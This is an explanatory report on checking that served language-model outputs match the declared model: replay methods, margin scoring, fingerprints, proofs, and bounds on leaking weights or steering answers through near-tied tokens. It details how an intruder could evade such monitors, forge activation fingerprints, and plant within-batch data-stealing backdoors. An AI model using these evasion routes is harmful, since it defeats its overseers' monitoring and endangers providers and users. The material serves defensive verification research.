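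In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) instead require every participant to use the same GPU model, the same driver and library versions, and kernels that add numbers in a fixed order. On their company's platform, anyone can challenge an answer, and a provider whose answer fails the replay loses money. In 10,000 runs on H100s, the prompt, logits and text matched every time. The engineers had to turn on memory error correction first, because faulty memory had caused mismatches.

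Runs on an A100 never matched runs on an H100, but the comparison required identical logits, and they differed by only about 0.0000001. The words may well have been the same. Alves and colleagues put the slowdown at 1.8%, but this is the company's own figure, from a test with a batch size of eight and an unnamed model.

### Reproducing the rounding afterwards

The other approach leaves the live service unchanged and has the verifier reproduce its rounding. *Hawkeye* does this for matrix multiplication. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's tensor cores behave by giving them chosen inputs. In one test, two large products cancelled each other out, leaving only a tiny third product. By shrinking the third until it vanished, they learned how many bits the chip keeps. They then wrote a simulator that runs on ordinary processors, and it matched the chips on all 100,000 random multiplications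 of 16 × 16 blocks.

The simulator is slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. At that speed, the multiplications needed to check 1,000 tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model would take more than an hour and a half. Badash and colleagues have not optimised the code, and they leave attention and complete models to future work.

Cankaya covers the missing steps. Nvidia's chips approximate exponentials, for example, so he ran every possible 32-bit input through the hardware and saved the results in a 4-gigabyte table. He also had to catalogue which kernel Nvidia's standard library uses for each matrix size, because he could find no pattern.

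His emulator reproduced a complete run of Qwen3-4B on an A100 to the last bit. For the H100, L40 and L40S, he tested parts of the model, and in two cases the match was not exact. On very short texts, the H100 sometimes used an unpublished Nvidia kernel, and 38% of the values in one step differed. On the L40, the emulator exactly matched a set of open-source Nvidia kernels, but with 8,000 tokens, 17% of one block's outputs differed from those of the standard library. These differences were typically in the last digit or two, but an exact check would still fail.

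A verifier with the right chips does not need an emulator. Cankaya found that ordinary, unmodified software gives repeatable results if the provider records five things:

- the chip model
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that the provider serves
- how the provider divides the model among several chips
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at every step

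The first four rarely change while the service is running, so the main extra work is logging one number per step. The verifier can fill the other places in the batch with dummy text. Recording the whole batch, which Cankaya mentions as an option, would be safer for mixture-of-experts models because the other requests affect how much work each expert gets.

With ordinary kernels, a verifier that needs an exact replay also can't use prefill to save time. Prefill processes the finished answer in one pass, which adds numbers in a different order from generating it token by token, so the verifier has to repeat the slower process.

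| Method | Tested on | Cost to the live service | What must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B on H100s | 24–36% lower throughput | Chip model and software |
| LLM-42 | Llama-3.1-8B on H100s; three Qwen models for correctness only | About 2% with one reproducible request in 11 | Chip model, software and size of the checking block |
| EigenAI | Unnamed model on H100s | 1.8% | Chip model, drivers, libraries and kernels |
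| *Hawkeye* | Matrix multiplication on three generations of Nvidia chip | None | Chip model and the order of larger sums |
| Cankaya's emulator | Qwen3-4B on an A100; parts of it on H100, L40 and L40S | Record-keeping only | The five recorded items |

All of them also need the same sampling settings and, unless decoding is greedy, the same seed.

### Can exact matching survive software updates?

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels take too much work to maintain, because engineers would need a second set alongside the fast ones and would have to keep rewriting it as models and chips changed. Gond and colleagues suggest this may be why companies mostly use exact inference for debugging and not for serving customers. Emulators have a similar problem, since any new kernel may add numbers in a different order. A company that freezes its software, as EigenAI requires, avoids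 the rewriting but also goes without improvements.

Cankaya replies that the provider can keep changing its software as long as it records what it used. The verifier then runs the same version or updates the emulator. He says that cataloguing the kernels for a particular model takes minutes, and when he read one mixture-of-experts model's code, he found no kind of arithmetic that the emulator lacks. He also points to a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its V4 models, which describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead. That is DeepSeek's own claim, but it suggests that at least one large developer finds the maintenance worthwhile.

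The reply is convincing for a verifier who can run the provider's software on the same chips. It is weaker for emulation, because a provider with its own unpublished kernels would have to explain them in great detail. The H100 result shows that one unfamiliar kernel is enough to prevent a match. Emulation could also take a lot of computing power. Cankaya estimates that a programme of random checks would keep between 3 and 275 server processors busy, depending on how many answers the verifier samples and how long they are, but says both figures probably need multiplying by at least ten.

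If the checker runs the provider's own software, its code can no longer stay simple, because it has to follow every update to the live server. It would also reproduce that server's faults. If Anthropic had declared its faulty August 2025 code as the correct version, an exact replay on the same kind of chip would have dropped the same tokens, and the check would have passed.

Exact replay lets the verifier notice very small changes. Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100 to see which changes stood out from the normal difference between the chips. Changing the method of calculating attention produced a difference about ten times as large as normal during prefill, but changing the batch size made almost no difference. A verifier using a different chip from the provider's could therefore miss requests that the provider had secretly added to a batch. An exact replay could reveal them, but only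 if the kernels are sensitive to batch size, so in an arms-control setting the verifier might prefer the provider not to use batch-invariant kernels.

### When one user's request affects another's answer

In some models, the output for one request depends on the content of the other requests in its batch, not only on how many there are. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 269 of 1,680 model files examined on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, one request could affect another's output.

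The cause was a form of dynamic quantization, which converts a model's internal values to 8-bit whole numbers as it runs. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so the software finds the smallest and largest internal values and divides the range between them into 255 equal steps. In these models, it measured the range across the whole batch. Suppose one user's values run from −1 to 1. If that user's request is processed alone, the software rounds the values to steps of about 0.008, and 0.13 becomes 0.133. If another request in the same batch contains a value of 50, the steps grow to 0.2 and the first user's 0.13 becomes 0.2.

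Replaying the first user's request alone can expose this, because the copy calculates the range without the other user's values and may produce a different answer. Replaying the entire original batch would reproduce the effect and hide it. But a mismatch doesn't prove that this happened, because running a request alone also changes the batch size. The verifier could separate the two causes by keeping the original batch size and trying several dummy texts in place of the other requests. If the answer changes with the dummy text, the requests are probably affecting each other. The test is less clear for mixture-of-experts models, where changing the dummy text could also change the size of each expert's calculation.

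A replay can find only the effects that its requests produce. Küchler and colleagues therefore built a checker that examines the model's structure before anyone uses it. The checker labels each user in the batch with a number and follows these labels through every operation, so each value carries the label of every user who might have influenced it. A user's output should carry only that user's label.

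Tracking every label for every value would take too much memory, so the checker keeps only the lowest and highest. When an operation combines two values, with labels (a, b) and (c, d), the result gets:

(min(a, c), max(b, d))

A value that depends only on user 3 has the label (3, 3). Combining it with a value from user 7 gives (3, 7), where the mismatch signals a possible leak. No later operation can make the two numbers equal. The model's weights belong to no user, so they have a neutral label that doesn't change the label of any value they are combined with.

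The checker took less than 30 minutes on even the most complex models. It proved that 361 of the files kept requests separate, but only for the input sizes that Küchler and colleagues tested. A provider would have to repeat the check for every size it used, since someone could build in a leak that appears only at certain sizes. The checker reached neither verdict on the other 1,050 files. It cannot handle models whose array sizes depend on the data, and it has no rules for some operations. Its proofs also hold only if the server batches requests correctly and runs the model as written. A verifier would have to test both conditions by replaying real traffic.

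## How does the checker score an answer when an exact match is not available?

A verifier often has different chips from the provider's, or doesn't know which kernels the provider used, so an exact comparison would reject honest answers. The verifier can instead measure how far an answer is from the one the trusted copy would have given, and check whether rounding could explain the difference.

Scoring answers this way lets the verifier go back to prefill, which processes every position of the finished answer in one pass. Prefill adds numbers in a different order, but a method that already allows for rounding can allow for this too.

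### Repeating the draw

To find out which token the server should have picked, the verifier has to combine the logits with the seed. Most serving engines, including vLLM, do this with the Gumbel-Max trick. The software uses the seed to generate one random number g_i for every token in the vocabulary, following a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. It multiplies this number by the temperature T, adds the token's logit z_i, and picks the token with the highest total:

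score(i) = z_i + T × g_i

With noise from this distribution, each token is selected with exactly its own probability. Many services filter the candidate tokens before sampling. A top-k filter keeps only the k most likely tokens, and a top-p filter keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, measures how far the provider's token c fell short of the winner in the verifier's own calculation:

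margin(c) = max_i (z_i + T × g_i) − (z_c + T × g_c)

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, the shared noise is 0.3, 0.7 and −0.1, and the temperature is 1. The scores are 2.3, 2.2 and 0.1, so the server should have picked the first token. If it delivered the second, the margin is 0.1, which rounding might explain. An error of 0.05 in each of the two logits, in opposite directions, would produce a tie. The third token has a margin of 2.2, which is far more than rounding normally produces. But the model gives that token a probability of about 9%, so a verifier who ignored the seed would have no reason to suspect it.

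Some services use the other method, which lays the probabilities along a line. There the verifier measures how far the draw landed from the claimed token's stretch. Karvonen and colleagues treat the draw u as slightly blurred by rounding and calculate how much of the blur falls between the ends of the stretch, a and b:

Φ((b − u) / σ) − Φ((a − u) / σ)

Here σ is the typical size of the blur and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the kettle example, a draw of 0.80 lands on "counter", and "shelf" begins at 0.910. If σ were 0.02, "shelf" would score about 2 in 100 million.

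A verifier also has to account for any shortcuts in the sampling. With speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, which often makes generation two to three times faster. The server would have to record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement for a rejected one, or a bonus token at the end of a fully accepted run. Karvonen and colleagues outlined a check for this but did not test it.

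### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 2,000 chat prompts. Each model ran in nine configurations. The five honest ones differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the model, and the serving software. The other four each had one fault:

- weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16
- an 8-bit format, FP8, for the cache of values that the model keeps from earlier tokens
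- a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0
- the wrong seed

The paper gives about a million tokens per configuration, although its tables count between 380,000 and 810,000.

It also reports that over 98% of tokens matched between provider and verifier. That holds for the two smaller models, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B the rate fell to 97% on a single A100 and 95% with Hugging Face's software. Even a very high match rate is less informative than it seems, because servers with the wrong seed still matched on 76–85% of tokens. A model often gives one token such a high probability that the random noise doesn't change which token is chosen.

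The verifier therefore averages the margins over many tokens. In 300 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, an honest server would produce about three mismatches, a server with an 8-bit cache about nine, and one with 4-bit weights about 24. The 4-bit weights are quick to detect, but in a short sample the 8-bit cache's extra mismatches could be due to chance. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, detecting the cache fault typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

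Karvonen and colleagues report detection as AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from the faulty server scores higher than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In their headline result, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. A verifier who must rarely accuse honest providers should look at a stricter version, which counts only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. These are the strict figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

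| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

A verifier should be wary of drawing conclusions from one token. On Llama 3.1 8B, about one honest token in 1,000 had a margin above 0.12, and one in 10,000 had a margin above 1.93. The worked example's margin of 2.2 would be rare there, but a busy honest server would produce such a margin many times a day. The top-p filter is a likely cause. If rounding pushes the highest-scoring token just outside the filter on one machine, the two machines will choose quite different tokens. When the verifier's own filter excludes the claimed token, the margin is infinite. Karvonen and colleagues cap extreme margins so that a few of them do not dominate the average.

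### Faults smaller than the honest noise

The last column of the table shows that, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average margin could not detect a temperature shift of 0.1 at all against an honest baseline that mixed A100 and H200 chips.

The worked example helps explain why. At a temperature of 1.1, the three scores become 2.33, 2.27 and 0.09, so the first token still has the highest score. The second would score higher than the first only at temperatures above 1.25. A server running slightly too hot therefore picks the correct token nearly every time, and when it picks a wrong one, the margin is usually small. The average margin was 0.02 for the honest A100 and rounded to zero for the hot server. Karvonen and colleagues flag a server only if it differs from the copy more than honest servers do, so the hot server passed.

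The average also did not reveal a simulated bug. In 1% of cases, the faulty sampler chose at random between the two most likely tokens, regardless of their scores. On mixed hardware, the few wrong tokens that resulted did not raise the average enough to notice.

Both problems went away when the verifier used the same kind of chip, the same number of chips and the same serving software as the provider. A few thousand tokens were then enough to expose even the smallest faults. Karvonen and colleagues also detected the bug on mixed hardware by setting all but the highest 0.01% of margins to zero before averaging. With 10,000 tokens, this separated faulty batches from honest ones perfectly.

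A similar remedy would probably work for the temperature: counting the tokens chosen from outside the verifier's filter. In their tables, the server running at a higher temperature chose such tokens 0.40% of the time, compared with at most 0.12% for honest servers running vLLM. In 10,000 tokens, that is about 40 compared with at most about 12.

Cross-entropy, a score that needs no seed, caught both faults. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to the claimed token, so it rises when a server picks unlikely tokens too often. But a dishonest provider can easily get around it. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model to 0.89 to offset the cruder weights, cross-entropy detected the substitution little better than chance. Token-DiFR still caught it, because the provider would have needed the right tokens, not just the right average cross-entropy.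 Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several scores together, which takes little extra compute once the verifier has the logits.

### Comparing internal values

When the provider and the copy produce the same token, Token-DiFR learns nothing about the calculation that led to it. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares the calculation itself. At each token the model produces a list of internal values, called activations, which typically has at least 4,096 entries. The provider compresses this list, a, into a short fingerprint, f:

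f = P × a

Both sides compress their activations into a fingerprint using a random matrix P, which they generate from a shared seed and which can have as few as two to 32 rows. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model to get its activations, then measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random compression roughly preserves distances, so activations that were far apart usually remain so.

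The fingerprints give evidence at every token, including those that match. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens detected 4-bit weights perfectly even under the strict measure, and 16 tokens detected the FP8 cache with a strict AUC of 0.998. Token-DiFR needed hundreds or thousands of tokens.

TOPLOC, an earlier scheme, records the positions and sizes of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and packs them into a polynomial to save space. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed the rival method Activation-DiFR, report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization. When they fitted thresholds to each model, TOPLOC could detect the FP8 cache but needed more data than Activation-DiFR. To reach an AUC of 0.999 on Llama 3.1 8B, TOPLOC needed 0.63 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 0.31. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 and the verifier on an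 H200, the figures were 32 and 7.25 bytes.

Neither scheme can check how the server chose its words. Suppose an intruder wants the answer to contain "shelf", although the seed would have selected "counter". The intruder can write "shelf", run the correct model over the finished sentence, and send the genuine activations. The verifier's copy processes the same sentence and gets the same values. The match shows only that the activations belong to the text, and anyone can produce matching activations for any text. In the experiments, Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or temperature under the strict measure.

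This makes fingerprints a poor defence against hidden messages but a better one against a provider using a cheaper model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider gains nothing from a cheaper model if it has to run the correct one anyway to compute the fingerprints. The speed of prefill weakens this argument, because a provider could write the answer with the cheaper model and then run the correct model over it once in prefill, which costs a third to a fifth as much as generating the answer with the correct model. If the cheaper model cost a tenth as much to run, the provider would still save more than half. Checking the tokens as well closes this loophole, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods for critical uses.

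### Setting the threshold

The most cautious threshold would accept every margin that rounding could cause. If rounding can move any logit by at most ε, it can move two logits in opposite directions, so an honest margin can reach 2ε, and filters can push it higher. *MarginGate* (2026) reports the largest change in any of the 50 highest logits when a request shared its batch with others. It was 0.52 for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.21 for Qwen2.5-7B. Model size does not explain the difference, because the largest change for Qwen2.5-14B was only 1.13.

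Under the cautious rule, the checker would accept margins up to 8.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. All three tokens in the worked example would pass, and so would most kinds of tampering. A useful threshold has to be lower, which means accepting some false alarms and measuring how often they occur.

In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the verifier generates a calibration set by running the model exactly as declared on trusted hardware, then sets the threshold so that batches from this set rarely score above it. The hardware must be trusted because a calibration set from a tampered server would make the tampering look normal. How the verifier caps extreme margins also matters. In their experiments, a good choice of cap cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five, and the best setting for detecting quantization was not the best for detecting rare bugs.

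Someone also has to decide which differences count as honest. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on Hugging Face's software, one token in 100 had a margin above 2.26, even though the weights and settings were correct. These differences were about as large as those from the FP8 cache, which Karvonen and colleagues had classed as a fault. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline for this model, but say the user must decide what to tolerate. They also suggest a simpler procedure, in which the verifier picks a small deliberate change, such as the FP8 cache, and accepts differences up to the size it produces.

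A single threshold can still cause more false alarms on some kinds of text than on others. Rounding can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied, and near-ties are more common where many words would fit. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate overall might therefore have a much higher rate on creative writing than on arithmetic.

*A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, a paper by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr due in December 2026, addresses this problem. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, by the same researchers, describes the method as grouping tokens by how uncertain the model was and evening out the false-alarm rate across the groups. Conformal methods work by ranking scores. Given 999 honest scores and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the verifier sets the threshold at the 990th lowest. If the next honest score comes from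 the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it lands above the threshold at most 1% of the time, whatever the distribution of the noise.

The conformal paper adds a test for whole answers, but the test controls the error only for a single check of the evidence. A monitor that runs for months repeats the check many times. If each of 100 independent checks has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%.

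*Anytime-valid detection* is about this second problem. In its measurements on four models, only 0.4–1.75% of honest tokens differed from the replay, but 41–87% of honest answers contained at least one that did, so the method can't simply count mismatches. Instead, it checks whether an answer contains a mismatch with a large margin, at seven margin levels. It uses 125 honest answers to choose the levels and another 125 to estimate how often honest answers reach each one.

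Since 125 answers is a small sample, the method assumes the highest rate that is plausible given those answers. If none of them reached a level, the method still assumes a rate of about 5.6% for that level.

The monitor then keeps a running total for each level, starting at 1. After every answer it multiplies the total by:

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer reached the level and 0 if it did not, q is the assumed honest rate, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, the highest value allowed for that rate, an answer that reaches the level multiplies the total by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. On honest traffic, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the total does not grow on average. The monitor raises the alarm when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes negative and does not grow on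 average has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever getting that high. Adding another 0.5% for the chance that the calibration was wrong limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs.

For comparison, the paper applied fixed thresholds from Rinberg and colleagues and raised an alarm at the first token those thresholds marked as dangerous. On all four models, this rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues had not said how a company should combine alarms over time, so the result is evidence against the first-token rule more than against their scoring.

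The 1% limit holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving stack stay as they were during calibration. A provider that updates its software weekly would have to recalibrate just as often. A sudden change in what users ask about could also raise the honest rate above q and cause false alarms.

### Proofs instead of replay

All of these methods require the verifier to run the whole model. A customer who rents a model because it is too large for their own hardware can't do that. With cryptographic proofs, the provider does most of the work and the customer only checks the result.

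Zero-knowledge proofs give the strongest guarantee, but they are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, assuming a separate proof for every token.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) certifies the finished sequence instead of the process that generated it. The system proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. The researchers report that this is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. The customer can check a proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds, but at 86 tokens a minute the provider would need nearly six minutes to prove a 500-token answer.

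A proof that covers the choice of words has to include the sampling step. Gumbel-Max sampling takes a lot of computation to prove because it needs a random number for every token in the vocabulary. *FlashProve-Next* cites a figure of about 218 committed values per vocabulary entry for each check. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, that would be almost 44 million values. Its alternative sorts the tokens into buckets and generates one noise value per bucket, but the provider would have to change its sampler to use it.

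Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, give up exactness for speed. Their provider records the execution trace, meaning every activation in the calculation, and commits to it with a tree of hashes. The tree lets the provider reveal a single value later and prove that it was in the original record. The verifier then follows a random path backwards through the model:

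1. It picks one of the output values at random and asks for that value and all the values that fed into it.
2. It recalculates the output value from those inputs and the model's true weights, and rejects the answer if the results differ.
3. It picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the user's prompt.

Anchuri and colleagues found that the traces of two different models tend to diverge only in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass even if the models differed. Checking a path is more complicated than checking isolated values, but a path always includes the late layers. It also ends at the prompt, which the provider can't alter without the customer noticing.

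This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes, but the method guarantees only that the verifier will detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the declared one. A lightly quantized version might not differ enough. The guarantee also does not cover a provider that runs the declared model but forges part of the trace. Anchuri and colleagues conjecture that such forgery is hard, and the natural attempts failed in tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B. The checks reveal some of the model's internal values, so a provider with secret weights would need extra protection.

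*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) combines the two ideas by producing full proofs for a random sample of the model's layers. Cheating confined to one layer goes undetected whenever the sample misses that layer. Both authors work for TrueOpen, a company that intends to deploy the scheme.

| Method | Extra work for the provider | Work for the verifier | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | None, apart from sharing the seed | One pass through the model | The model, settings and draw were as declared, within the noise |
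| Activation-DiFR or TOPLOC | Computing and sending fingerprints | One pass through the model | The text and the activations fit the declared model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes per answer, even for small models | Seconds | The specified calculation produced this output |
| Sampled execution trace | Milliseconds | A few random paths | The provider did not use a substantially different model |

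A company that owns the weights and already has a verification server has little reason to use proofs, since replay takes less computation and can also check the draw. Proofs are more useful to outside customers, for whom Anchuri and colleagues also propose a version with two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers disagree, the verifier repeatedly halves the disputed part of the calculation until it reaches a single step that it can check itself. This takes few rounds even for a very large model. But the two servers would first have to agree on how to round numbers, or the search could end at a harmless difference between their chips.

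## How much influence can pass the check, and how many answers must be checked?

A threshold loose enough to accept ordinary rounding errors will also accept some deliberate changes that look just like them. An intruder would need trillions of these changes to steal a model through its answers, but may need only one to reverse the answer to a question.

### Counting the acceptable tokens

Rinberg and colleagues measure this leftover freedom in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two options. At each position in an answer, they estimate how likely rounding errors would be to make each token the winner, given the seed. The tokens whose likelihood is above a threshold form the admissible set, A_t. An attacker who wants to pass the check has to pick one of them, so the token at position t can carry at most this many bits:

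log₂ |A_t|

Here |A_t| is the number of tokens in the set. If only "stove" is acceptable, the attacker can send no information. If "stove" and "counter" are both acceptable, the choice between them can carry one bit, and a choice among four tokens could carry two. The limit for a whole answer is the sum of the limits at each position. Without the check, the attacker could choose any token in the vocabulary and send about 16 bits per token.

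This limit holds however the attacker encodes the message, so the defender does not have to guess the method.

At most positions only one token is acceptable, so the average is far below one bit. One of the paper's theorems turns this into a rate. If a fraction p of positions have q acceptable tokens and the rest have one, an attacker who stays undetected can send at most

(p + ε) × log₂ q

bits per token, where ε is a small allowance for luck. With two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions, that is about 0.02 bits per token. A model file of 1 terabyte contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it would take

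8 × 10¹² / 0.02 = 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

A company that sends out a terabyte of tokens, at two bytes each, every day would need 800 days to produce that many, whereas the theft would take one day without the check.

The theorem applies when the person receiving the message does not have the seed, and it needs three further conditions:

- The random numbers for each token depend on the tokens already chosen, so nobody can work them all out in advance.
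- A cryptographic hash function generates those numbers, using a secret key that the attacker does not have.
- The attacker can use that function only a limited number of times, roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

The last condition stops the attacker from trying a huge number of possible answers and sending the one with the most open positions. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could enforce it by requiring the server to deliver tokens at a minimum speed. If the attacker and the receiver both know the seed, only a looser theorem applies, which sets the limit at the logarithm of the number of complete answers the checker would accept. Rinberg and colleagues expect that a careful attacker could get close to this limit.

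The proof also assumes that each position is open independently, with the same probability p. In practice, p varies a great deal. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with one seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and arranged the answers as a tree that branches wherever they differ. About 5% of the points in the tree had two branches, and 0.2% had more. When they repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, only 0.2% of the points branched. If these were the only open positions, the two setups would allow leaks of about 0.05 and 0.002 bits per token, respectively. A provider could therefore reduce the leak considerably by making its service more repeatable.

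### The leakage experiment

To measure the leak on realistic text, Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens with four open-weight models. They sorted every token into one of three classes and gave each class a maximum amount of information:

| Class | Which tokens belong to it | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
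| Safe | Those in the admissible set | log₂ of the size of the set |
| Suspicious | Those outside the set but among the model's eight highest logits | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | All others | About 16 bits |

The middle class lowers the false-alarm rate. Rounding sometimes pushes an honest token out of the admissible set, but the model usually still ranks that token highly.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could send less than 0.5% of the data that an unchecked server could, or at most about 0.08 bits per token. That is four times the rate in the worked example, and it would slow the theft of a 1-terabyte model from one day to more than 200 days. Longer prompts, of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, weakened the result only slightly.

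The paper gives two different false-alarm rates for this result. The rate is less than 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The lower figure is more plausible because the paper's plots show false alarms in percent, so the abstract is probably missing a percent sign. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* also applied the recommended cutoffs to 250 honest answers from Llama-3.2-3B, containing about 52,000 tokens. Its reported alarm rates imply that about four of those answers contained a dangerous token, or roughly one token in 13,000. Even at 0.01%, about one honest 500-token answer in 20 would contain a dangerous token, so a company couldn't treat every dangerous token as an attack.

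The 0.5% limit also depends on suspicious tokens staying rare. Rinberg and colleagues kept only settings where fewer than 0.5% of honest tokens were suspicious, but an attacker can send more of them. In *Anytime-valid detection*, a simulated attacker without the seed sent an estimated 0.12 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1.5 times the limit, and none of the tokens counted as dangerous. A company that investigated only dangerous tokens would have missed this attack, so it has to count suspicious tokens too.

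The prompts in the leakage experiment were ordinary conversations. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) found that an attacker can weaken the bound by choosing inputs for that purpose, which reduces the slowdown from 200 times to about 100 times.

Slowing a leak by a factor of 100 would still be useful. Many data-centre operators take hours or days to respond to an incident, so a leak that lasts for months gives them time to find it. If a thief gets only 1% of the weights each month, the model may be obsolete before the copy is complete. But the limit applies to each token, so a company that sends out ten times as much text could lose its weights ten times sooner.

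### When one bit is enough

A limit that protects a file of eight trillion bits does little to protect a short secret. At 0.02 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in 12,800 tokens, or about 26 answers of 500 tokens each. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the key. *Anytime-valid detection* also concludes that limiting leaks to a few hundredths of a bit per token may prevent bulk theft but does not keep small secrets safe.

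The same problem affects agreements to limit AI development. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes that a verifier pick outputs at random and ask the provider to show that a permitted calculation predicts them well. The better the prediction, the less room the outputs have for smuggling out the results of undeclared work, though a short result, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, would still fit.

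Changing what a user reads can take even less. The rest of this analysis is inference from the bound, because Rinberg and colleagues measured leakage but did not test steering.

Suppose a user asks whether a contract allows early cancellation, and the model assigns "Yes" and "No" the same logit, 4.00, as the first word of its answer. The seed adds noise of 0.33 to "Yes" and 0.30 to "No", so "Yes" should win by 0.03. Rounding could reverse such a small gap, so both words are in the admissible set. An intruder who prefers "No" can deliver it and pass the check. The bound counts this as at most one bit, even though the user has received the opposite answer.

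The intruder doesn't need to change anything else. The model continues from "No" and gives reasons for it. Since the copy predicts each token from the logged text before it, the rest of the answer matches the replay as well as any unaltered answer would.

The intruder can do this only when the draw happens to be close. Suppose the checker accepts any margin up to m, and the temperature is T. For a choice between two words with this kind of seeded noise, an intruder who always takes the preferred word when the checker would accept it multiplies the odds of that word by

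exp(m / T)

With m = 0.1 and T = 1, the odds rise by about 10.5%. The intruder can therefore raise a 50% chance of the model saying "No" to 52.5%, but a 1% chance only to 1.1%. A tight threshold leaves the intruder little influence over clear questions and modest influence over contested ones. Even so, a shift of 2.5 percentage points across a million users would change 25,000 answers.

A loose threshold allows far more influence. The most cautious rule for Qwen2.5-7B accepts margins up to 8.4, which could raise the odds of an answer more than 4,000-fold. An answer that the model would give 1% of the time could then appear 98% of the time.

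At a temperature of zero, the server adds no noise and always picks the word with the highest logit. The intruder then has no choice of answer for most questions. But if a prompt's top two words are nearly tied, the intruder could change the answer every time someone sends that prompt.

A longer answer gives the intruder more versions to choose from. If the check would accept either of two tokens at 2% of positions, a 300-token answer has about six such positions, and so 2⁶ = 64 acceptable versions. Most of them probably differ only in wording, because near-ties are common between words with similar meanings. The intruder would also have to generate many of these versions to compare them, and a minimum delivery speed would leave little time for that.

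An exact replay would remove the problem, because only one token would be acceptable at each position. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a less demanding step, in which the server breaks near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. The gain may be small, because the server and the copy could produce different results on whether two tokens were close enough for the rule to apply, and an intruder could exploit that uncertainty instead.

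### How many answers to replay

The bound applies only to answers that are replayed. In any other answer, an attacker can use all 16 bits of every token, so a 256-bit key would fit into 16 tokens. Replaying even a small share of answers would expose bulk theft. At 16 bits per token, a 500-token answer holds one kilobyte, so a 1-terabyte file would take a billion answers. A company that replayed 1% of its traffic would replay about ten million of them.

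For rarer changes, the chance of replaying one depends on how many answers the intruder alters. Say the intruder alters 1% of answers and the company replays a random 1%. The chance that a given answer is both altered and replayed is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Over N answers, the chance of replaying at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N

For 30,000 answers this comes to about 95%. The company would replay about 300 of them, and on average three of those would be altered.

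Rinberg and colleagues calculate that 460 replays give a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer when 1% are altered. If the verifier needs 100 altered answers to make a convincing case, the number of replays rises to 12,460. At a replay rate of 1%, the company would have to serve about 1.2 million answers for the verifier to replay that many.

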